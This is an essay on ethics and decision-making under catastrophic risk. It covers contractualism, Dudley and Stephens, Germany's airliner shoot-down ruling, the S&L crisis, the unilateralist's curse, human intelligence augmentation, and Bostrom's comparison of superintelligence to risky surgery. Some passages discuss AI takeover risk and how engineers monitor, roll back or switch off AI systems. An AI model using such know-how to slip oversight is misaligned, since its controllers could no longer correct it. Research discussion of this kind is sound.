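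This argument requires the alternative to be better for each person, not just better on average. Suppose 100 people have an infection and doctors can treat them only by putting a drug in the water supply. Without the drug, half of them have a 5% chance of survival and half have a 95% chance. With it, everyone has a 70% chance. The drug would save 20 lives on average, but it would lower the stronger half's chance of survival by 25 percentage points. If nobody knows who is in which half, the drug raises each person's chance from 50% to 70% as far as anyone can tell, so the doctors can justify it to all of them. If a test then shows who is in which half, the doctors can no longer justify the drug to the stronger half in this way.

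Real gambles often divide people in this way, as geoengineering may divide hot regions from cool ones. The old and the young may have different interests in how soon anyone builds superintelligence.

When interests conflict, Frick favours the person with the strongest complaint. In the infection example, the weaker half would each lose 65 percentage points if the doctors withheld the drug, against 25 for the stronger half if they used it, so the doctors should use it. But this rule can lead to more deaths. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 others. The safety measures would save two lives on average, but no single worker has as strong a complaint as the trapped man, so Frick would rescue him. With 1,000 other workers, the company would give up saving 20 lives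 on average to rescue him. Frick admits that his theory goes too far at some point and must be combined with principles that count total losses.

### The people who lose

Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes who may be sacrificed depend on the chooser's ignorance. In the example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 thick and one thin, and a rescuer must choose whether he shoots at the thin box or the thick ones. Shooting at the thin box will kill the person inside. The thick boxes will stop the bullets, but the 25 people inside will have permanent scars. If the rescuer won't choose, the villain will kill everyone. Death is worth 0, life with the scars 9.5, and full health 10.

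If the rescuer can see that a woman named Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that he must save her. If the boxes are opaque, any of the 26 hostages might be in the thin one. A shot at the thin box then gives each hostage an expected utility of 25/26 × 10, or 9.62, while shots at the other boxes give each 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or 9.52. On Frick's approach, the rescuer should therefore let the person in the thin box die. Rüger thinks contractualism was meant to rule out just this kind of sacrifice, in which one person dies to spare others a much smaller harm.

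Frick's supporters can reply that each hostage would want the rescuer to choose this way, and that people accept small risks of death for modest benefits whenever they drive to a restaurant. This is a good reply unless the rescuer could have looked inside the box but preferred not to know. Frick allows a doctor to skip a test that would identify the victims if it is very expensive, which implies that someone who can find out cheaply should.

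Another objection is that judging risks by people's prospects leaves those who are harmed with too little compensation. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, calls this the *callousness objection* and illustrates it with Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. Jeb is one of ten million people who live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten of them will be hurt. If we judge by outcomes, Jeb's lost arm outweighs any passenger's lost holiday, and air travel should be illegal. If we judge by prospects, air travel is acceptable, but Endörfer argues that Jeb is then owed compensation only for the tiny risk, which is $1 if an arm is worth $1 million.

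A defender of Frick could answer that paying $1 to each of the ten million people costs the same as paying $1 million to each of the ten who are injured. Most people would rather have the insurance than the dollar, so full compensation is also in their interest before anyone is injured. This answer works for an injured arm, but the dead can't be compensated, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they faced.

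Individual prospects also leave out whether people will live or die together. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, presses this problem against views like Frick's. Suppose another vaccine has a 0.1% chance of failing for all million children at once and otherwise saves them all. Each child's prospects are the same as with the second vaccine, and so is the average number of deaths. But the second vaccine will almost certainly leave about 1,000 children dead, while with the other probably none will die, but all million might. Someone deciding for a whole society could reasonably care about this difference. Showing that a gamble with human extinction improves each living person's odds may therefore not be enough to justify it.

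### Killing someone who will die anyway

In July 1884 a storm left the crew of an English yacht adrift in an open boat. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the youngest, Richard Parker, who was 17 or 18, and they and a third man ate his body. The jury found that the three men would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that Parker, who was much weaker, was likely to have died before them. That December, the England and Wales High Court ruled in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* that the killing was murder and sentenced both men to death. The Crown later commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

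Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, argued that the killing might have been pointless, because a ship might have found the men the next day or might never have come. This is the weakest part of his reasoning, since any gamble can be dismissed by considering only the cases where it makes no difference. He left out the possibility the men were gambling on, that a ship would come too late to save them if they starved but in time if they ate.

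He made a stronger point when he asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" If necessity excuses killing, the people who stand to gain will decide when it is necessary and whose life matters least. Dudley and Stephens chose the person least able to resist, though the jury saw no greater need to kill him than to kill any of the others. Another judge, Grove, added that if no ship came, the same excuse would let two of the survivors kill the third, and then let the stronger of those two kill the other.

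The best reply is that a ban on killing might have left four people dead instead of one. Suppose each had a 5 in 100 chance of survival if nobody was killed, and the three survivors of a killing had an 80 in 100 chance. Drawing lots would have given each of the four 3/4 × 0.80, or a 60 in 100 chance. Frick's argument would support such a lottery. Grove's warning doesn't defeat it either, because three deaths are still fewer than four if the alternative is that everyone starves. But Dudley and Stephens held no lottery, and the killing cut Parker's chance from something small to zero, so the reply defends an agreement the men never made. The court would probably have rejected a lottery too, since Coleridge called it "somewhat strange" that an American court had wanted sailors to choose victims by ballot.

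Germany faced a similar question after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A law passed in 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that the law violated the passengers' right to life and human dignity, because the state would be treating them as objects and killing them to save others. It also ruled that the constitution did not let the government use military weapons in such an emergency.

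The court called the claim that the passengers had consented to being shot down by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that they would die anyway, because the constitution protects a life equally however little of it is left, and because people on the ground can seldom know that the passengers are doomed. Pilots told the court that they can learn little about what is happening inside another aircraft. In January 2003 an armed man had circled over Frankfurt in a stolen plane, threatening to crash into the European Central Bank, but he landed and turned out to be confused and acting alone.

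Uncertainty by itself wouldn't justify a complete ban. Suppose an airliner with 150 people aboard is heading for a building with 2,000 inside, and everyone in both will die if it hits. Shooting it down kills 150 people for certain, while holding fire kills 2,150 if the plane hits and nobody if it doesn't. Shooting saves lives on average if the chance of a hit is above 150/2,150, or about 7 in 100. The court's conclusion depends on its claim about dignity, which has to hold even when the odds strongly favour shooting.

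Critics can attack that claim in two ways. First, the passengers' deaths are a side effect, since the rescue would succeed just as well if the plane were empty, whereas Dudley and Stephens needed Parker's body. Second, everyone sometimes flies and sometimes stands in a tall building, so a rule that allows shooting may improve each person's chances beforehand. This second argument doesn't rely on the fiction of consent, because it requires only that someone could justify the rule to each person. The court answers that the state must protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means, which don't include killing innocent people. That will convince anyone who thinks rights can never be overridden to save more people, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

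The court limited its ruling in two ways. It saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, because they could save themselves by surrendering. It also left open whether people might have to sacrifice their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying society, so the ruling doesn't settle what a state may do when the default is everyone's death.

### Replacing a greater harm with a lesser one

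Frances Kamm defends a narrower permission to harm people who would be harmed anyway. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many philosophers think a bystander may turn it onto another track where it will kill one person, but may not save the five by throwing that person in its path, even if he would only be paralysed. Pummer discusses a case where the bystander can do either. Throwing him then seems better, since he would rather be paralysed than dead. Kamm calls this *secondary permissibility*, meaning that an act that would normally be wrong becomes acceptable as a substitute for a permissible act that would harm the same person more.

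This principle does not support Dudley and Stephens, because killing Parker was not a lesser harm to him than letting him take his chances. It doesn't cover the airliner either, because the passengers die either way and the crash is the hijackers' crime, not something the air force could permissibly have done. If a pilot was otherwise allowed to shoot down a plane and was about to, the principle would allow him to disable it instead, even in a way that injured the passengers. It protects the victim by requiring the substitute to be better for him, a requirement missing from the argument that "they will die anyway".

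*Against substitutive harm* rejects even this narrow permission, on the grounds that the person harmed is worse off than he would permissibly have been. One argument for this is that the bystander may also leave the trolley alone, in which case the man on the side track is unharmed. This objection is strong if the bystander mentions turning the trolley only as an excuse for throwing the man. It is much weaker if he would really have turned it, because being thrown then saves the man from death. So here too, the chooser has to be honest about what would happen by default.

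### Gambling for resurrection

Someone facing ruin may have good reason to take a gamble that is terrible for everyone else. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has only $95 million in assets. If it closed today, the owners would get nothing, and a public insurer would pay the missing $5 million. The managers could instead put the money into property deals that have a 20% chance of success.

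| Millions of dollars | Close today | Gamble and win (20 in 100) | Gamble and lose (80 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assets** | 95 | 130 | 60 |
| **Owners receive** | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| **Insurer pays** | 5 | 0 | 40 |

The gamble is worth 0.20 × $30 million, or $6 million, to the owners. It raises the insurer's average loss from $5 million to 0.80 × $40 million, or $32 million, so together they lose $21 million on average. The deals would need at least a 50% chance of success to break even overall. But the owners gain from any chance above zero, because the insurer bears all the extra loss if the deals fail.

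The gambler who used bold play at roulette was in the same position as these owners, except that he was betting his own money. "Nothing to lose" is true for the owners only because they don't count what other people have to lose.

American savings and loan associations (S&Ls) faced this temptation in the 1980s. They lent money for decades at fixed rates and borrowed it from depositors for much shorter periods. Interest rates rose steeply between 1979 and 1981, which reduced the value of the old mortgages and left many S&Ls insolvent, according to Benston. At the end of 1982, 415 insolvent S&Ls with $220 billion in assets were still open, according to the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, whereas the crisis eventually cost about $160 billion.

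The fund that insured S&L deposits had only $6.3 billion in reserves in 1982. Regulators kept insolvent S&Ls open and cut the capital they had to hold from about 5% to almost nothing, hoping that falling interest rates would rescue them. The regulators were also gambling for resurrection, with public money. *The Savings and Loan Crisis* counts 705 insolvent S&Ls in 1985, with $358 billion in assets.

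The difference between $25 billion and $160 billion doesn't measure how much the gambling cost, because a collapse in property prices in the Southwest also caused heavy losses. Brewer (1992) provides more direct evidence. He examined the interest that S&Ls paid on large deposits and the returns on their shares, and concluded that owners and managers of poorly capitalised S&Ls were subject to *moral hazard*, the temptation to take risks at somebody else's expense.

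The economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer thought looting fitted the evidence better than gambling, and Macroresilience's *Negatively Skewed Bets and Fraud* (2009) supports them. An owner who takes money out of an S&L before it fails doesn't need its investments to succeed. Macroresilience adds that an owner with most of his wealth in one S&L should avoid gambles with even odds and prefer investments that usually pay off but occasionally lose a fortune. That is a good point about solvent S&Ls, but it has less force for insolvent ones, whose owners had already lost their stake. Some executives both looted and gambled. Calavita, Pontell and Tillman's *Big Money Crime* describes them stealing from their own companies and speculating with insured money.

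To prevent both looting and gambling, someone without a stake in saving the bank should take control before the owners have nothing left to lose. More generally, when a person in trouble recommends a desperate measure, others should ask what he would lose if it failed, and recalculate how good the measure has to be with their own losses included.

### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can also take too many risks on others' behalf. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members can each launch a plan that affects all of them. If each member acts on their own judgment, someone will launch it more often than is good for the group.

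Suppose a plan is harmful, and each of five people has an independent 0.2 chance of mistakenly thinking it is good. If any one of them can launch it, the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group. All five judge the plan correctly with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so the chance that somebody launches it is about 67%. With ten people, it would be 89%.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the *winner's curse* in auctions. The winner valued the item more than anyone else did, and so has often paid too much. Someone about to act alone should similarly ask why nobody else has. If a plan is as likely to be good as harmful and each person judges it correctly 80% of the time, then a plan that one person favours and four oppose has only a 1 in 65 chance of being good. The curse is weaker if people make the same mistakes. If all five rely on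 the same faulty study, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a launch is back to 20%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in situations where the unilateralist's curse could apply. According to the EA Forum (2022), members of a group can follow it by discussing the plan before anyone acts, agreeing on a procedure for deciding together, or adopting a norm of deferring to the others. The Forum's examples of such situations include geoengineering by a single country and the introduction of rabbits to Australia.

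But deference can also block good plans. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. How often deference blocks good plans depends on the rule. In the table below, each person still has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, whether the plan is good or harmful.

| Rule for five people | Chance a harmful plan goes ahead | Chance a good plan goes ahead |
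|---|---|---|
| Anyone may launch it | 67% | Almost 100% |
| Three must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring unanimity prevents nearly every disaster but also blocks two in three good plans. Majority voting does well at both preventing disasters and letting good plans through, which suggests that people should pool their judgments rather than give everyone a veto. But a majority can still be wrong, and the people who would be harmed may not have a vote.

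If the only choice is between letting anyone act and giving everyone a veto, the better rule depends on how likely humanity is to survive by default. Suppose good and harmful plans are equally common. If the default chance of survival is 5%, a harmful plan can lower it by at most 5 percentage points, while a good one might raise it by 25. Letting anyone act then raises the chance by about 11 points on average, and requiring unanimity raises it by only 4. If the default chance is 95%, a good plan can add at most 5 points, while a harmful one might take away 25. Letting anyone act then lowers the chance by about 6 points on average, and requiring unanimity raises it by about 1.

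People who believe that everyone is doomed can misjudge the default as easily as the plan, so this reasoning doesn't by itself justify their acting alone. If five people estimate *d* independently, the one with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to do something drastic, and his estimate is also the most likely to be too low. Before he acts on it, he should find out whether people who have seen the same evidence and would bear the same risk agree that the default is so bad.

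## Making humans smarter as an alternative to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has almost no chance of surviving superintelligence built with present methods, and they do not think today's researchers can make it safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they suggest enhancing human intelligence so that more capable researchers could try to solve the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment can be solved, but not by people who are so bad at telling when they are wrong. Alchemists, for example, were sure they understood how to make gold. In most fields people survive such mistakes, and failed experiments eventually correct them, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Humanity therefore needs people who can tell in advance whether an idea will work. Einstein did this with general relativity, which he worked out from slight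 evidence long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people one or two steps beyond Einstein could do it reliably.

Many AI researchers would rather have an AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve it would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody would know how to check its answer. Enhanced humans would at least start with the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else.

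Yudkowsky and Soares are uncertain about the plan to augment human intelligence, but they have spoken to biotech researchers who see promising approaches. In 2023 Yudkowsky called augmentation one "Hail Mary pass", or desperate last attempt, among several. The others included using brain scanners to train people to rationalise less, and copying a human brain onto a computer. He doubted there would be time for genetic engineering. He and Soares don't want humanity to rely on augmentation alone.

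### What has to happen first

The plan to make humans smarter begins with a halt to AI development. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a race between augmented humans and AI to one between cyborg horses built with 1908 technology and the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a car may be possible, but engineers will build the car first. The plan is for many brilliant researchers to spend years or decades on alignment, which an arms race would not allow. Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike human enhancement to support the halt anyway.

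Yudkowsky and Soares also want enhancement to be gradual. They want the researchers to be visibly altruistic from the start and to work in an institution that gives them good incentives. They think it entirely reasonable to worry that such a group might seize power, but they expect the problem to be manageable, if not necessarily easy.

### The chance that the whole plan works

Each step of the plan depends on the one before. Suppose governments have a 0.2 chance of stopping AI development for long enough, augmentation has a 0.3 chance of producing the researchers in time if they do, and those researchers then have a 0.3 chance of solving alignment. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, or just under 2%.

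These numbers are invented, and the later ones are easy to set too low. A world that can maintain a ban for decades is probably more careful and cooperative than ours, so it would also be better at running an augmentation programme. Each probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Researching augmentation doesn't require anyone to give up other work on alignment, so most of the plan's 0.018 chance of success is added to humanity's chance of survival without it, which a critic might put at 0.08. Rejecting the plan because 0.018 is smaller than 0.08 would be right if humanity had to give up its other chances, as the patient did when he took a drug that left him too weak for surgery. Dismissing the plan because it fails 98 times in 100 is also a mistake, because that compares it with a guarantee.

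To see how much augmentation adds, suppose humanity has a 0.05 chance of survival without a lasting stop. With one, it has a 0.20 chance even if nobody works on augmentation, because another path might succeed or the ban might last. Augmentation then has a 0.09 chance (0.3 × 0.3) of saving people in the remaining 0.80 of cases.

| | Chance of survival without augmentation research | With it |
|---|---|---|
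| **No lasting stop (80 in 100)** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Lasting stop (20 in 100)** | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| **Overall** | 0.080 | 0.094 |

The research adds about 0.014 to humanity's chance of survival, slightly less than 0.018 because the augmented researchers will sometimes solve a problem that humanity would have survived anyway. If the research does no harm, it is worth doing as long as *c* is below 0.014, equivalent to about 115 million of the 8 billion people alive today. In a discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a post about the dangers of human intelligence amplification (HIA), one participant guessed that between $200 million and $1 billion might be enough to develop a powerful genetic method within 5 to 10 years. Even a hundred times that amount would be small compared with 115 million lives.

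A stop is a separate decision with much larger benefits and drawbacks. In the table, it raises the chance of survival from 0.05 to 0.20 even without augmentation. A stop that eventually fails is still worth something, because everyone who would have died at the start lives for as long as it lasts. Doubling the chance of a stop to 0.4 would raise the overall chance of survival by about 4.4 percentage points, while doubling the chance that augmentation works in time would raise it by only 1.4. On these numbers, Yudkowsky and Soares are right to put the stop first.

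### Several paths at once

Ten plans that each have a 5% chance of success may be much better than one. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one works is about 40%. If their outcomes are fully correlated, the plans all work or all fail together, and the chance of success is still 5%.

The paths Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind fall between these extremes, because all of them need AI development to stop. Suppose a stop has a 20% chance of lasting and, if it does, each of ten paths has an independent 25% chance of success. Each path still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or about 19%, and adding more paths can't raise it above 20%. Once there are several good paths, humanity gains more by making a lasting stop more likely, or by finding a path that doesn't need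 one, than by adding more paths like these.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on genetic methods of augmentation, thinks that people underfund it because they don't coordinate. In an *FAQ* from 2026, he asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up augmentation. If everyone independently funds only the field they think most important, the others may get almost nothing. This is a good argument for giving augmentation the next few researchers and the next few million dollars. It becomes weaker as a field gains people and money, and it doesn't justify funding a path that has no chance of working.

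### What biologists can do in 2026

Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already buy embryo tests that claim to predict intelligence. Nucleus Genomics launched a new version of its test in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), which draws on the company's white paper, the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos should differ by an average of 14.3 IQ points. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo instead of an average one should add half of that, or about 7 points.

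We can check this figure against the white paper's claim that the score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. Siblings' IQs typically vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. A score that explains 19% of the variance therefore has a standard deviation of √0.19 × 10.6, or about 4.6 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 7.1 points. The company's claims are therefore consistent with each other, though they could still be wrong.

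There are good reasons to doubt embryo screening for IQ. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated that choosing among ten embryos would gain only about 3 IQ points. Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) notes that many couples get only two or three viable embryos from a round of IVF. The American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately pick out the embryo with the highest IQ, and the company said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised doctors not to use this kind of screening yet.

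Even if the score is as good as Nucleus claims, choosing among embryos won't produce anyone smarter than Einstein. The best of 100 embryos would be about 12 points above average and the best of 1,000 about 15, because each extra embryo helps less than the one before. Benson-Tilsen has gains of 30 to 50 points in mind. He would combine eggs or sperm grown from stem cells with repeated rounds of selection or gene editing, so that scientists could build on each gain without waiting for a child to grow up.

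Conception, a Californian start-up, announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and then into early human egg cells. Scientists have grown mouse eggs this way since 2016, and the resulting pups were healthy and fertile. But Business Standard's *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* reports that Conception has not yet grown its human eggs to maturity and has a lot of work to do before it would consider clinical trials.

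Growing sperm from stem cells is at a similar stage. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* describes a University of Pennsylvania experiment in which some human cells began but did not finish meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm. Some companies claim to have gone further, but Delange (2026), in *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*, treats their plans to sell the technology as premature.

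Nobody knows whether the small effects of thousands of genes still add up in a child with an unprecedented combination of them. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's FAQ objected that researchers might need decades to discover side effects. Benson-Tilsen expects health problems if anyone pushes a trait too far. The children would bear this risk without consenting to it, which is another reason for gradual enhancement.

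### Too slow to matter

The most common objection is that augmentation will arrive too late, which lowers *a* without affecting *d*. The researcher Carl Shulman raised it in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (Shulman 2023). *We have to Upgrade*, the 2023 post he was replying to, estimated that people would be able to upgrade themselves in about 15 years but would lose control of AI in about 6. Shulman expected little from the available enhancements before artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. He wrote that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, so it is relevant only if AGI is a long way off.

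Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, estimates that this approach would take 40 to 50 years in total. He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years to become widely available and the children to take at least another 20 to grow up and contribute, and he allows some years for them to solve the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this, which is why they want to stop AI development first. The objection still matters to them because it shows how long the stop would have to last. If a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 40 years is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. For that chance to reach the 0.2 used in the chain, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be about 4%.

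Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it will. He argues that today's AIs got most of their skills by copying people, so their rapid progress doesn't show that they can produce new ideas as people do. One reader replied that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can teach it skills that the people who wrote the tasks lack. This reply weakens Benson-Tilsen's case for longer timelines, but his argument for making humans smarter requires only a modest chance that AGI is decades away.

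Benson-Tilsen supports this with a simple calculation. He assumes that AGI would kill everyone and that it has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. He also assumes that augmentation would save the world in 50 years, or in 40 with more funding. The extra funding then helps if AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. He works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and the table adds a lower and a higher chance.

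| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Chance of reaching year 40 | Gain from saving the world in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 5% | 13% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

Even someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year, and so thinks it will probably arrive within 14 years, should value the ten years highly. At a 20% yearly chance, the gain almost disappears. The calculation also assumes that augmentation is certain to save the world. If it has only a 30% chance of doing so, the gain at a 5% yearly chance of AGI falls to about 1.5 percentage points, which is still a lot for a research programme to achieve.

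Stopping AGI completely for ten years would help exactly as much as getting augmentation ten years sooner, since either way humanity faces the danger for 40 years instead of 50. The choice therefore depends on which is easier to achieve. One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* left a neuroscience PhD on human enhancement because he came to think the technology was 50 to 75 years away. He decided that the same effort would gain more time if it went toward delaying AGI. Benson-Tilsen would answer that a delay is wasted if nobody uses it to work on a lasting solution.

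Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody knows how to do it and each experiment could take months or years. Geneticists can learn from billions of living people which genes are associated with high intelligence, while researchers who want to alter adult brains have no comparable data. Adult brains are also less flexible and harder to reach. Shulman is also doubtful about implants that connect brains to computers, because many differences in ability arise early in the brain's development. He suggests using them instead to let American and Chinese leaders verify that they are telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty, which would make the stop more likely to last.

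### Smarter people might build it sooner

Some people who benefit from augmentation might go to work for AI companies. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen sets out the case against his own field, assuming that anyone can get the technology. Brilliant people would speed up research that depends on difficult new ideas, including theoretical work on AGI. They would help much less with regulation, which depends more on patient explanation and negotiation. AI companies would also offer them money and status.

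Alignment might benefit less from smarter people than AGI research would, even if both fields attracted equally talented people. AGI researchers can test many ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones work, but alignment researchers can't safely experiment on the superintelligence they worry about. Alignment may also depend more on wisdom and patience, which IQ tests don't measure. One commenter observed that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI.

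This objection adds *h*, because a failed attempt would damage humanity's other chances. In the example, augmentation research raises the overall chance of survival from 0.080 to 0.094. That benefit disappears if failed research destroys more than about 19% of humanity's other chances. A small acceleration of AI would therefore not make the research a mistake, but a large one would.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen replies with the *reversal test*. Few people think humanity would be safer if everyone were less intelligent. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. But even if a higher level would be safer in the long run, getting there could be dangerous. He admits in the second part that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and that a rapid change could weaken their control over dangerous research.

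His better reply is that doing good with a powerful technology takes more understanding than doing harm with it. Someone can build a lethal AI by trial and error, because the failed attempts along the way kill nobody. A safe AI may have to work the first time, so its makers need to understand it in advance. Smarter people may also recognise the danger sooner. If they cured diseases and made everyone richer without AGI, there would be less reason to build it.

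The objections about speed and danger also partly cancel out. If AGI arrives in ten years, children born after 2026 will be too young to help with alignment or to help build AGI. They could contribute much to either only if AGI takes decades, and in that case a lasting stop would also limit the harm they could do. But a stop would be better at preventing large training runs, which need enormous data centres, than at preventing theoretical work, which a few people can do on ordinary computers.

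Some harm could come before the children grow up. Benson-Tilsen worries that companies or governments might hurry to build AGI before enhanced people could overtake or stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if neuroscientists partly decoded how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the discovery first. Shulman raises a similar problem with copying brains onto computers. Funders can reduce this risk by favouring genetic methods, which reveal less about how thinking works.

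### Whether anyone could trust the enhanced humans

Millidge argues that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Humans already have selfish drives, and some scheme, betray their allies and become worse as they gain power. Nobody understands well how genes influence character, and anyone who tried to breed for kindness would have to wait about 20 years to see the results.

Engineers have far more control over an AI than over an enhanced human. They can choose its training data, monitor much of its reasoning, alter it and return it to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Once they have one trustworthy AI, they can copy it, but every enhanced child would be different. Millidge also asks what anyone could do if 10% of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths, who, unlike an AI, couldn't be switched off.

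If he is right, *a* is lower because the enhanced researchers might not use their talents for everyone's benefit, and *h* is higher because they might take over. If AI is easier to align, as he claims, *d* is also higher, so he is making three objections.

The first two are strongest against the plan he describes, which is much larger than the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose. He imagines people with IQs of perhaps 300, grown in artificial wombs. At $100,000 each, a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million of them, and society would soon depend on their decisions. A few thousand researchers somewhat more capable than Einstein would have much less power. They would also grow up among ordinary people, who could judge their character over many years, and they couldn't copy themselves onto thousands of computers. But the project might be hard to keep small once the technology existed.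 Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

The third objection is less convincing. Engineers can inspect and correct today's AIs in ways that would be impossible with humans, but they need these methods to work on a system much smarter than they are. Millidge himself says that the control they have today is "likely far from sufficient". The objection should also compare a superintelligence with a modestly enhanced human. Even if an AI is easier to control than a person of equal ability, it may be far more capable than any person, so a failure could do more damage.

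### If the default is less dangerous than that

Many people reject the premise that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, *d* is higher and augmentation has less to add, though it is no less likely to work.

Suppose an optimist thinks humanity has a 0.90 chance of survival without a stop and 0.92 with one, and agrees with the other numbers in the chain. Augmentation research would add about 0.0014 to the chance of survival, a tenth of what it added before. That is still equivalent to more than 11 million lives, so the optimist should also be willing to pay for the research if it is harmless. But the case for a stop is much weaker, because a stop raises the chance of survival by only 2 percentage points and delays whatever good superintelligence might do. Bostrom, for instance, thinks building superintelligence could be the better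 gamble.

The optimist should also be far more worried about side effects. For Yudkowsky and Soares, or anyone who starts near the 0.08 in the earlier example, the research is worthwhile unless its failure would reduce humanity's other chances by more than about a fifth. For the optimist, the limit is a reduction of about 1 part in 600. Two people could therefore agree about how likely augmentation is to work and how much it might speed up AI, and still reasonably disagree about whether to fund it.

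## Superintelligence as a risky operation

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Bostrom takes as his default a world in which nobody builds it, and replies that one could equally say everyone dies in that case. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades unless medicine improves radically. A superintelligence that shared human goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

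He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, because a player would be safe if he put the gun down. He prefers to think of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day, and the risk adds up over the months. The operation might kill him at once or give him many more years in better health.

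The paper takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Bostrom does not claim this view is correct, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### When launching raises life expectancy

In the simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which means an average lifespan of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, he assumes that everyone dies immediately.

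Let *x* be the risk of failure. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the rule *a* > *d* again, with no cost and no extra harm. Never launching is worth 40/1,400, or 0.029, of what success is worth, so a launch needs only about a 3 in 100 chance of success.

For the general form, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. If the death rate stays at *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*. Never launching is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

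*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

| Quality of life after success | Highest risk if success brings 1,400 years | Highest risk if it brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Even if success added only 20 years to the 40 people already have, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below a third.

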